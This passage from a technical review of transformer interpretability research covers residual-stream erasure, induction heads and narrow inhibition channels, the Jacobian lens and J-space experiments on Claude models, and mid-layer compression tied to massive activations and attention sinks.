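The sum x + w can be shorter than x only if x·w is sufficiently negative, so a fall in length is direct evidence that w cancels part of x, though it doesn't show which part. The falls surprised Heimersheim and Turner, who suggest that these models may predict σ well enough to cancel old writes. A commenter noted that all the falls occur in the last two layers and suspected that they are related to the models' different tokeniser and unembedding.

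A write that has shrunk is easier to recover than one that a later component has cancelled, because a component with large enough reading weights can still pick it up. Heimersheim suggested that models may have a few circuits that amplify information needed much later.

### Writes left in place

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, show that a model can be finished with a write without removing it. They trained small two-layer transformers to put 16 or 32 different numbers in order. Each layer had a single head, so the final state was the sum of only five vectors:

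e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

Here e is the token embedding, and a and m are what the attention and MLP in each of the two layers write to the stream. Of the 40 models, 17 needed both attention layers to sort correctly. In those 17, the researchers let the first MLP read a₁ and then subtracted a₁ from the stream, so that no later component received it directly. This rarely changed the top prediction, which stayed the same at 98.5% or more of the output positions in every model and at 99.9% on average.

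The results for m₁ varied more between models. Gatmiry and colleagues left m₁ in place for the second layer and removed it just before the final readout. In 12 of the 17 models, the top prediction stayed the same at 91% or more of the positions. In the other five, it stayed the same at only 2% to 47%, so m₁ also contributed directly to the answer in those models. They conclude that the readout in the 12 models needs only e, a₂ and m₂, although they removed a₁ and m₁ only in separate tests.

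A write can safely stay in the residual stream if later components read along directions nearly orthogonal to it. Wang's maps of virtual weights suggest that this is common in language models, since many pairs of heads are less strongly connected than chance would predict. But a sorting model with two heads has few writes to keep apart, whereas in a deep language model every unused write still increases the stream's norm and interferes with any reading direction it overlaps.

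### Does erasure free up bandwidth?

Elhage and colleagues inferred that models need memory management because many components share the stream. If a shortage of dimensions causes erasure, models with narrower streams should erase more. *toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* describes a related experiment with a toy transformer that kept information about a coin after that information no longer mattered for predictions. The author expected a narrower stream to force the model to drop the information, but narrowing alone did not, probably because attention could recompute it from the earlier tokens. This is only indirect evidence about erasure, because the experiment tested whether the information remained, not whether any component cancelled a write.

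Erasure could also serve purposes other than freeing space. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end, so the embedding of "the" also raises the score of "the" as the next token. Removing that embedding early would keep the model from repeating the word it has just read, which might explain some of the opposing neurons in GPT-2's first layers. This explanation fits the erasure of L0H2's output less well, because GELU-4L uses separate matrices for embedding and scoring.

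A later layer may also be correcting an earlier one. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) studies a small model that predicts the next vector in a sequence. Heads in the model's first layer write towards the correct answer, and heads in its third layer write in the opposite direction. The paper's hypothesis is that the early heads overshoot and the later ones compensate.

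Gurnee and colleagues found something similar near the end of GPT-2 Medium, where many neurons lower the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years. These neurons are active far more often when the next token is a year, which suggests that their function isn't to rule years out. Gurnee and colleagues think that they work with neurons that raise the same scores, and that the combined effect is a better-calibrated estimate. Copy suppression and self-repair can also produce writes that oppose earlier ones.

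Some cancelling may clean up interference. Gerstner and Schütze found that the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B sometimes cancels a negative "again" component in the residual stream on texts that have no obvious connection with the word. They suggest that this component came from unrelated features whose directions overlap with that of "again".

Unlike these other explanations, the bandwidth explanation predicts that later components will write in the directions that erasure clears, and that blocking erasure will make those writes harder to read. Janiak and colleagues had a way to block most of the erasure in layer 2, but they did not report how this affected later writes or the model's loss.

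## Routing: how information reaches the layers and positions that use it

Information that stays in the residual stream has no effect unless a later component reads the direction in which it was written. If that component is working at a different position in the text, attention has to carry the information there.

### Up through the layers and across the text

Information moves through a transformer in two ways. Whatever a component writes at position 20 remains available there to every later layer, unless later writes cancel it or are large enough to obscure it. Information can move from position 20 to position 35 only through an attention head.

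Each move from one position to another uses a layer. A head in layer 5 reads the states after layer 4, so what layer 5 computes at position 20 can reach position 35 only from layer 6 onwards. If GPT-2 Small computes something at position 20 in layer 11 of 12, only the heads in layer 12 can still move it to later positions. Information can't move back to an earlier layer or position.

Information can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom only if the model outputs a token, which becomes the input at the next position. This route carries little information, because choosing one of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens conveys at most 15.6 bits, whereas a state consists of 768 numbers.

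### What a head can read

The matrix M, which turns a state into what a head copies, is the product of two smaller matrices, M = OV. In GPT-2 Small, V takes the state's dot product with 64 vectors, and O turns the resulting 64 numbers into a vector that the head can add to the residual stream. The head cannot copy any part of the state orthogonal to all 64 vectors.

Two more matrices, Q and K, determine where the head attends. The score that position i gives to position j is

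sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ QᵀK xⱼ

Models divide the attention scores by a constant, then apply a softmax to turn them into attention weights. Like V, Q and K each read from the residual stream along 64 directions, so a head has three sets of reading directions and one set of writing directions.

An earlier head can therefore affect a later one in three ways, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition, after the matrix that reads the earlier head's output. Through Q or K, that output changes where the later head attends, and through V it changes what the later head copies. V-composition makes two heads act like one. If each head attends one token back, the pair moves information two tokens forward, using the product of their two copying matrices. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers that could combine like this. In the two-layer, attention-only model that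 Elhage and colleagues analyzed, however, such pairs contributed little, and the important connections were those in which one head changed where another attended.

### Induction: one head steers another

The best-known example of routing is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. If a tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the name has already appeared once, the model should predict "urs" after reading a second "D".

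1. At the first "urs", a head in layer 1 attends to the token before it and writes P e there, where e is the embedding of "D" and P is the head's copying matrix. The state at "urs" now also records that the previous token was "D".
2. At the second "D", a head in layer 2 computes its query from e. At the first "urs", it computes its key from P e. The score between the two positions therefore contains the term eᵀ QᵀKP e. Training has shaped QᵀKP so that this term is large when the two tokens are the same.
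3. The layer 2 head attends to the first "urs", copies that token's embedding to the current position and so raises the logit of "urs".

The matching position must score high enough to outweigh all the other positions combined. If 99 other positions each score 0, a score of 5 gives the matching position 60% of the attention, and a score of 10 gives it 99.6%.

The layer 1 head changes the prediction only by changing where the layer 2 head attends. The information it passes on, that the preceding token was D, does not need to appear in the model's output.

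Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help predict the next token. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier occurrence. When the current token had not appeared before, the heads attended to a special start token and did almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads in the same basic way.

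### Narrow channels between heads

In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that some messages between heads need only one or two directions. They studied GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads involved. A head in layer 3 (counting from zero) detects that "John" occurs twice. Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 read its output and write another signal. A mover head in layer 9 reads that signal in its query, attends less to "John" and copies "Mary".

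Merullo and colleagues tried to find these connections in the weights, using a score that Elhage and colleagues had proposed:

score = ‖W₂W₁‖ / (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖)

W₁ is the matrix the earlier head writes through, W₂ is the matrix the later head reads through, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random heads. Merullo and colleagues then used singular value decomposition to split each head's copying matrix into 64 pieces, each reading along one direction and writing along one direction. One piece of an inhibition head in layer 8 scored five standard deviations above the average piece, and the other inhibition heads had similarly dominant pieces.

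The whole-head score can hide such a connection. Suppose the 64 pieces are equally strong and the later head reads only one of them. The other 63 add nothing to the numerator but make ‖W₁‖ eight times larger (√64 = 8), so the whole head's score is an eighth of that one piece's score.

Deleting these pieces one at a time tested whether the model uses them. The mover head normally attends more to "Mary" than to the first "John", and deleting the top piece of one inhibition head usually reduced this preference by 7% to 14%. The effect is modest, but the other inhibition heads were still sending their signals.

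They also replaced an inhibition head's whole output with a vector along its one important direction. The vector's sign determined whether the mover head avoided the first name or the second. The channel therefore carries a position in a list and no information about the names themselves. When they patched these directions between pairs of nearly identical prompts, the model's preference for the correct name fell by 97.5% on average, and its answer switched in 35% of cases.

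A channel this narrow can reach capacity long before the residual stream does. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and had the model name the missing one. They varied the strengths of three inhibition directions together and mapped which object the mover head attended to. Each list position had its own region in the three-dimensional space of strengths, but with 9 or 10 objects the regions became small and began to break up. Setting the strengths to suit the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the strengths, so this is a test of the channel rather than a way to improve the model. The results suggest that part of the model's trouble with long lists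 comes from the signal that selects an item, since the items are still in the text for attention to copy.

The study found no comparable low-dimensional channel for K-composition, which induction heads use. This may be because a previous-token head must pass on the identity of any token in the vocabulary, which takes many more directions than signaling "first" or "second". The evidence comes from two small models, and mainly from a circuit that researchers already understood. The method also cannot compute clean query and key scores for models with rotary position encoding.

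### The Jacobian lens

A few heads use the inhibition signal for one task. Other information has to be available to many components, because the text that follows may depend on almost any fact related to it. For example, once a model has identified an animal as a spider, it might have to output the animal's number of legs, its diet or its name in French.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such widely readable information in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds directions that on average make the model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

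Suppose one makes a small change to the state at position t after layer ℓ. This changes the final states at t and at later positions. For small enough changes the relationship is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The J-lens uses the average of this matrix:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average runs over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Applying the lens to a state gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

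lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens.

The difference matters when middle layers store a concept in a form that the unembedding does not read. Suppose they store "spider" along a direction a, and later layers add 2 units along b for each unit of a, where b is the direction the unembedding uses to score "spider". If a and b are orthogonal, the logit lens does not detect "spider" in a state that contains only a. The J-lens detects it because the averaged Jacobian maps a to a + 2b.

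Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, the corresponding row of W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used these vectors both to read states and to change them. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the states, while leaving everything orthogonal to those two vectors unchanged, changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer in 70% of cases.

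An explainer, *J-Space* (2026), applied the lens to a similar prompt in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. "Spiders" ranked first at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the lens reading on a much smaller model, but not the swap.

### What the averaging favours

The J-lens can miss strong effects because it averages over contexts. If a direction raises a word's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens misses it even if the model relies on it heavily. This may happen with GPT-2's inhibition signal. The signal to avoid the first name favours a different word in every sentence, so its average effect on any one word is probably small. Neither study tested this, but the example suggests that the J-lens and the search for narrow channels find different kinds of routing.

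Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive. For a direction v of length 1, they write the strength of the lens's response as a product of three factors:

‖Jv‖ = a(v) ρ_τ(v) ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on later final states. The other two lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the effect stays much the same from one later position to the next, and ρ_c is high if it is similar in different contexts. A direction with a = 10, ρ_τ = 0.2 and ρ_c = 0.5 has a response of 1, which is lower than the 1.62 for a direction with a = 2 and 0.9 for both other factors.

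In four open models, the J-lens's leading directions scored high on all three factors. Ostrow and colleagues also trained small transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables, varying one factor at a time, and the lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every case. The lens is therefore good at finding a topic that lasts for a paragraph and poor at finding information that changes with every word, such as part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens for faster-changing information.

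They also point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian in any actual context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) takes a more favourable view. It treats the J-lens as a linear approximation to what later layers do, and concludes that its readings reflect a few concepts in the upcoming text. Ostrow and colleagues object that this argument relies on a theorem for Gaussian data, under which the average slope of a function equals the slope of its best-fitting line. For f(x) = x³, both slopes are 3 if x has a standard normal distribution. If x is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Real states are far from Gaussian because a few of their coordinates are enormous.

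These objections limit what a J-lens reading can prove, since it describes an average tendency. The swaps are stronger evidence because they test what a direction does on a particular prompt.

### The J-space and its capacity

A model's vocabulary has more tokens than its stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap, as in superposition, and weighted sums of them can produce any state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of only a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. The J-space component of a state is the nearest point in the J-space, and the rest of the state lies outside it.

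For example, if a plane has three J-lens vectors, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, and only one can be used at a time, the J-space is three rays from the origin. The nearest point to the state (3, 1) on these rays is (3, 0), which is the state's J-space component, and (0, 1) is left over. The J-space does not fill the plane, even though the three vectors span it. When k vectors can be used at a time, each set of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. Barez and colleagues use "J-space" differently, for the range of layers in which the lens works best.

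To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues kept adding them to their reconstruction of a state until the next one improved it less than a random direction would. The median number was close to zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the middle layers. Those vectors explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

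As *J-Space* points out, the J-space's 10% share of the variance is not a 10% share of the dimensions or the information. Variance is a squared quantity, so a component with 10% of it is about a third as long as the whole (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the averaging favours can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. The low figure is therefore a finding about these models rather than a consequence of the method, but on its own it does not show how important the J-space is.

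The swaps are more informative about that. In one test, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered questions with an unstated intermediate step. The researchers built a vector for each concept from average states, without using the lens, and split it into its J-space component and the rest. They then swapped each part separately with the matching part of another concept's vector.

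| What they swapped | New item among top five answers | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The rest | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component typically held 6% to 7% of the variance in the first test and 10% to 15% in the second. Its strong effect in the first test is not very surprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on what the model outputs. The second test is better evidence, since the model never outputs the intermediate concept. The last row suggests that the rest of the vector works mostly by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space.

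The vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", which would be a flaw in the experiment. In a test of this, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer, as one would expect if the model uses that concept to compute the answer.

### Which layers use it

The J-space seems to work differently at different depths in the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues place the band in which it carries lasting, abstract content between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers, the lens readings are mostly noise. Within the band, the top word often stays the same over several positions. In the last few layers, the lens mainly shows the next token.

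Intermediate results appear in order within this band. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at about 71% depth in Claude Opus 4.5. The product, 42, did so about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the model carries out the calculations across layers at one position.

Writing out the steps reduces the model's need to carry intermediate results from layer to layer. When researchers deleted the most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero in the strongest version of the test. Most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less. Accuracy on school maths problems fell far less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the written tokens carried the intermediate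 results back to the first layer.

The lower boundary of the band is uncertain. The early layers may hold no information the model could put into words, or they may hold such information in a form that an average over so many later layers misses.

### Evidence of broadcast

If the J-space supplies information to many components, this should be visible in the weights. To test the route from layer to layer, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the length of its output relative to the output for random directions. This ratio reached about 10 for J-lens vectors in the middle layers, but stayed near 1 for the directions that individual neurons write along.

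The comparison somewhat favours the J-lens vectors, because the lens picks out directions that have a large average effect on the final state, and a direction can have such an effect by producing a strong response in the next MLP. An MLP also never receives one direction alone, and the rest of the state affects which neurons switch on. The researchers call the measure a first approximation. They also matched each neuron with the direction most similar to its weights, choosing from equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions. In the middle layers, a J-lens vector was the best match for 60% to 65% of neurons, compared with about 15% in earlier layers and the 50% expected by chance.

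To study how information moves between positions, they looked for attention heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and without mixing them up. They called the top 1% of heads in the middle layers broadcast heads and switched them off. They then counted how many of the lens's top 25 words remained at each position.

| Heads switched off | Top words that remained | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
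| Broadcast heads | 67% | 5% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 86% | 2% |

The first column gives the most strongly affected layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that these heads change what the J-space contains and affect the output only indirectly. The table supports only part of this conclusion, because switching off broadcast heads removed about 2.4 times as many top words as switching off random heads, but also changed 2.5 times as many predictions. Relative to random heads, broadcast heads therefore affect the output about as much as they affect the lens readout.

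Another experiment tests the route between positions more directly. The researchers added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the states of a user's message and later had the model say whether it had detected an inserted thought. To name the word, the model has to carry it from the earlier positions to the answer. The model named the word in 54% of trials normally and in 9% with the broadcast heads switched off. Switching off random heads did not lower the rate.

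J-lens vectors also align more strongly with the matrices that carry content between positions (V and O) than with those that determine where heads attend (Q and K). This distinguishes the J-space from the inhibition channel, whose signal works by changing a query. A model seems to use some directions mainly to carry content and others to control where heads attend.

### What drops out of a list

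In one of two experiments on what the J-space discards, Claude read lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues counted a word as present if it was among the lens's top 25 at any layer in the middle band.

When the words in the list were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, however long the list became, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, the lens showed nearly all 80 after the first few, including words the model had not yet read. The lens was evidently showing the category rather than a memory of the list.

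When the category changed, words from the old one quickly disappeared from the readings. After eight animals, a single colour was enough for colour words to dominate. In lists of four blocks of 20, each category was gone within a few words of the next one starting. Within a block, words remained long after the model had read them, so the arrival of a new category did more to clear the old one than the passage of time did.

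The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, suggest that the figure of 25 is too high as a count of separate ideas, because several active vectors can describe the same thing. They estimate one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in all.

The researchers describe the old category as evicted, but what changed is how much information about the animals attention brought to the new comma. Each comma has its own state, which began as the embedding of a comma, so nothing removed the old category from the stream. The animals are still represented at their own positions, where later heads can read them.

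The measure also makes words compete to some extent, because only 25 can be in the top 25. If the scores of 40 colour words rise, "horse" can drop out even if its own score stays the same. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings do not depend on the cutoff of 25, but in any ranking a word's place depends on the scores of other words.

A further test gives some evidence of real competition. Claude was told to concentrate on two other things while copying a sentence. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, they appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance (46% against 53%). When one was a sum, the model tended to put its answer and the other concept at different tokens, and they shared a token only 9% of the time, against 29% expected by chance. The answer appeared at some token of the copied sentence in 72% of trials, down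 from 95% when the sum was the only extra task.

### Settling on one reading

The other experiment gave the model an input that was partly one word and partly another. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the state h had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

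share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

This measure makes no use of the J-lens. It is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to α, so a mixture with 30% of A had a share of around 0.3. From about 38% depth, the share stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some threshold value of α. Even with the most ambiguous mixture for each pair of countries, the states in the middle layers mostly ended up near one country or the other, depending on the sentence. The switch happened over a range of α that narrowed steeply between about 21% and 42% depth, and this range narrowed sooner in the J-space than outside it.

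This result does not depend on the lens, so it is good evidence that the middle layers do something different from the early ones. It is weaker evidence that the model loses the proportions of the mixture, because the share measures position along a single line and the value of α could be preserved in other directions. Mixed embeddings also never occur in ordinary text. The result resembles the activation plateaus in GPT-2 Small, where later layers reduced small departures from a real state. Both may come from the same tendency to move unusual states towards typical ones.

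### Information outside the J-space

A J-lens reading can miss a concept because the concept has no single token. For a question whose unstated step was "photosynthesis", the lens could show only the fragment "phot", and its success fell sharply as words took up more tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues built an alternative lens from passages that lead up to a chosen word. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but it sometimes skipped the intermediate step and showed the answer too early. Neither lens shows how concepts fit together, so a reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal which role the model has assigned to each.

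A model can also use information that is absent from the J-space. Claude can continue a text with a fixed line width and break the lines in roughly the right places, which requires some count of the characters, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where it broke lines.

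Even when a concept is in the J-space, a task may rely on another copy. Given a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language. When it was asked for a famous author in that language, the swap changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when it was asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The language was therefore available by at least two routes, and the swap affected only one.

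A model can also bring information into the J-space when a task requires it, as the character counts show. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did not identify the components that do this, so it is not yet known how the model selects which information to bring in.

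## Compression across depth: what the middle and late layers keep

The J-space is a small part of each state. Other researchers have measured whole states, layer by layer, and several report that language models compress their representations in the middle layers. The main measurements are matrix entropy, intrinsic dimension, and mutual information with the current and the next token. These can fall when the states merely change in size or direction, so a fall does not by itself show that the model has discarded information.

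### Matrix entropy and the mid-layer dip

Matrix entropy describes how evenly a set of states spreads over different directions. Take the states at every position of a prompt after one layer and stack them as the rows of a matrix. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … measure how much of the states' total length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The share of direction j is pⱼ = σⱼ² / Σₖ σₖ², and the entropy is

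H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

H is zero if all the states lie along one line, and ln n if they spread evenly over n directions.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, computed this for Pythia-410M, a GPT-style model. Entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the end. The dip deepened during training and was deeper in larger Pythia models. BERT, which reads a whole text at once, kept high entropy throughout, and Mamba, which is not a transformer, had a fairly flat curve. Among five image models, only the one trained to predict the next patch had a dip. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-token training makes a model filter information in its middle layers.

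They also found that, within each layer, the dip appears in the stream just after a component's write is added. The normalised copies that components read, and the writes themselves, are only mildly compressed. Skean and colleagues suggest that the additions filter out noise, but entropy can also fall when no write cancels anything.

### Low entropy without loss

Suppose a prompt has two tokens whose states, u and v, are orthogonal vectors of length 1. Each direction has a share of ½, so the entropy is ln 2 = 0.69. Now add the same vector c to both states, where c has length 10 and is orthogonal to u and v. The states u + c and v + c point in almost the same direction. The squared singular values are now 201 and 1, so the shares are 0.995 and 0.005, and the entropy falls to 0.03.

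Adding c loses no information, because subtracting it restores both states exactly. A linear probe doesn't need to subtract c, since reading along u − v gives 1 for one state and −1 for the other. The distance between the states is √2 ≈ 1.41 both before and after c is added.

Distances can even grow while entropy falls. If later layers triple u and v and lengthen c to 100, the distance rises to 4.24 and the entropy drops to 0.004. The dip is therefore compatible with the finding that the smallest distances between prompts grow with depth. (Those distances compare the last states of different prompts, while matrix entropy usually compares positions within one prompt, so the two could move separately anyway.)

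The shared vector makes the states about ten times as long, so after normalisation the difference between u and v reaches the next layer at a tenth of its former strength. Low entropy of this kind is therefore relevant to whether the difference can be recovered robustly, but not to whether it can be recovered exactly or whether later layers use it.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

In real models, the main cause of the dip seems to be a single state vector that is far longer than the rest. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. In most of them, the state at the first position, which usually belongs to a special start token, grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in an early layer. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations. Entropy drops at the same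 layer, which for a given model does not depend on the text.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that entropy must drop when the first state grows much longer than the others. If M is the squared length of the first state and R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, the leading direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. For example, 100 orthogonal states of length 1 have an entropy of ln 100 = 4.61. If the first grows to length 100 and the other 99 stay the same, then M = 10,000 and R = 99, so the leading direction's share rises to 99% and the entropy falls to 0.10.

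In the middle layers of Pythia-410M, the upper limit on entropy from this argument almost equals the measured entropy, so the long first state accounts for nearly all of the dip. An ablation in LLaMA3 8B supports this. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted only what the first layer's MLP writes at the first position, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

This probably also explains where within each layer Skean and colleagues found the dip. Normalisation gives every state about the same length, so the first state no longer dominates the copies that components read. Most writes don't contain the massive activation either, because only a few components produce it. The copies that the middle layers read are therefore much less compressed than the stream.

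Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations appear and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early components write enormous values to a few coordinates, the stream carries them through the middle layers, and one or a few late components write values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in layer 2 adds the massive activations and the MLP in layer 31 of 32 removes them. This is a counterpart to adding and subtracting c, and a much clearer example of cancelling in a large model than a negative cosine between a layer's output and its input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also found that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. Entropy can also recover if the other states lengthen, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues observed towards the end of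 the network.

Massive activations are closely tied to attention sinks, which are tokens that many heads attend to but copy almost nothing from. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere, and many heads attend to the first token. A few huge coordinates dominate that token's state, so normalisation turns it into nearly the same vector on every text, which gives heads a fixed target. In the middle layers of LLaMA3 8B, at least 85% of heads gave the first token 30% or more of their attention on average, but no heads did after the ablation.

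Massive activations and sinks don't have to occur together. Sun and colleagues removed massive activations but kept the sinks by changing how models normalise their states. They could suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. If massive activations cause most of the dip, a model can presumably predict text just as well without most of the dip.

Some of the dip may still reflect the text. Skean and colleagues found that repeating tokens lowered entropy in Pythia's middle layers, which is consistent with repeated tokens having similar states. One could measure the text's contribution by leaving out the first position and subtracting the average state before calculating the entropy.

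### Why middle layers suit other tasks

Many applications use a model's states as summaries of a text, for example to sort documents by topic. Skean and colleagues tested 32 such tasks and found that some intermediate layer nearly always did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues connect this with compression. They divide a model into an early phase that mixes information across positions, a compressed phase from about 20% to 85% of its depth, and a final phase that refines the prediction. On their account, the compressed phase keeps high-level content and discards redundant detail, which makes its states good summaries. (In Claude models, the layers in which the J-space carries lasting content fall mostly within the same range.)

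Intermediate layers also did better than the last in BERT and Mamba, which don't have a pronounced dip, so the dip cannot be the general explanation. A simpler explanation is that the last layer's states are used to predict specific words. Suppose two scathing film reviews break off at different points, so that the next word should be "was" in one and "actor" in the other. Their final states have to differ to predict those words correctly, although similar states would be more useful for sorting the reviews by sentiment.

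When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the logit lens to predict ordinary text from each layer, the predictions kept improving until the last layer. When they instead trained linear probes to answer multiple-choice science questions, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the model and then declined. The decline is evidence that the answers become harder to decode in the late layers, and it doesn't depend on measuring entropy.

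### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which a state can vary locally. States that lie along a curve have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if the curve winds through all 768 dimensions of the stream. Researchers estimate it from the distances between neighbouring states. In d dimensions, doubling the radius around a state takes in about 2ᵈ times as many neighbours, so an eightfold increase means d is about 3. Adding the same vector to every state leaves all distances unchanged, so a shared vector like c does not affect this measure.

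Studies disagree about how intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of variables needed to describe the states, changes in the middle layers. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured it in five models with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional stream, using the last token's state in 20-token passages. Intrinsic dimension was only on the order of ten, and in four of the models it peaked between about layers 6 and 20. It stayed low for shuffled text, and untrained models had no peak.

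Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found a fall in Qwen3-8B, their main model, and the same pattern in four others. One of these was Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of a model in Cheng and colleagues' study, so the choice of models probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

The two groups' results may differ because they chose different states. Cheng and colleagues compared 10,000 unrelated passages at a time. Zhang and colleagues used a model's states as it wrote up to 30 tokens of an answer to each of 50 maths problems. That gives at most 1,500 states, and many of a state's nearest neighbours may come from the same answer. Cheng and colleagues also saw the dimension fall after its peak, so the two groups may partly be describing different layers.

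A rise or fall in dimension does not show whether information is lost, because even a one-dimensional curve can pass through any number of distinct states. Probes give better evidence, and the two studies' probe results largely agree. In Cheng and colleagues' models, probes became worse at detecting a passage's length and which words it contained as the dimension rose to its peak, while their accuracy on grammar and meaning came close to its maximum. In later layers, the probes regained some of their accuracy on individual words.

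Zhang and colleagues used word patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the rule ABBA. They trained a probe to recognise rules in one vocabulary and tested it on another. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where probes for the identity of the latest word did worse. In both studies, surface detail became harder to decode at middle depth, but intrinsic dimension rose in one and fell in the other. Intrinsic dimension therefore seems to be a poor guide to the loss of surface detail.

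The probes also differ in their inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on what each layer writes to the residual stream, not on the whole state. Their result shows that middle layers write little about a word's identity, but the state may still hold what earlier layers wrote about it.

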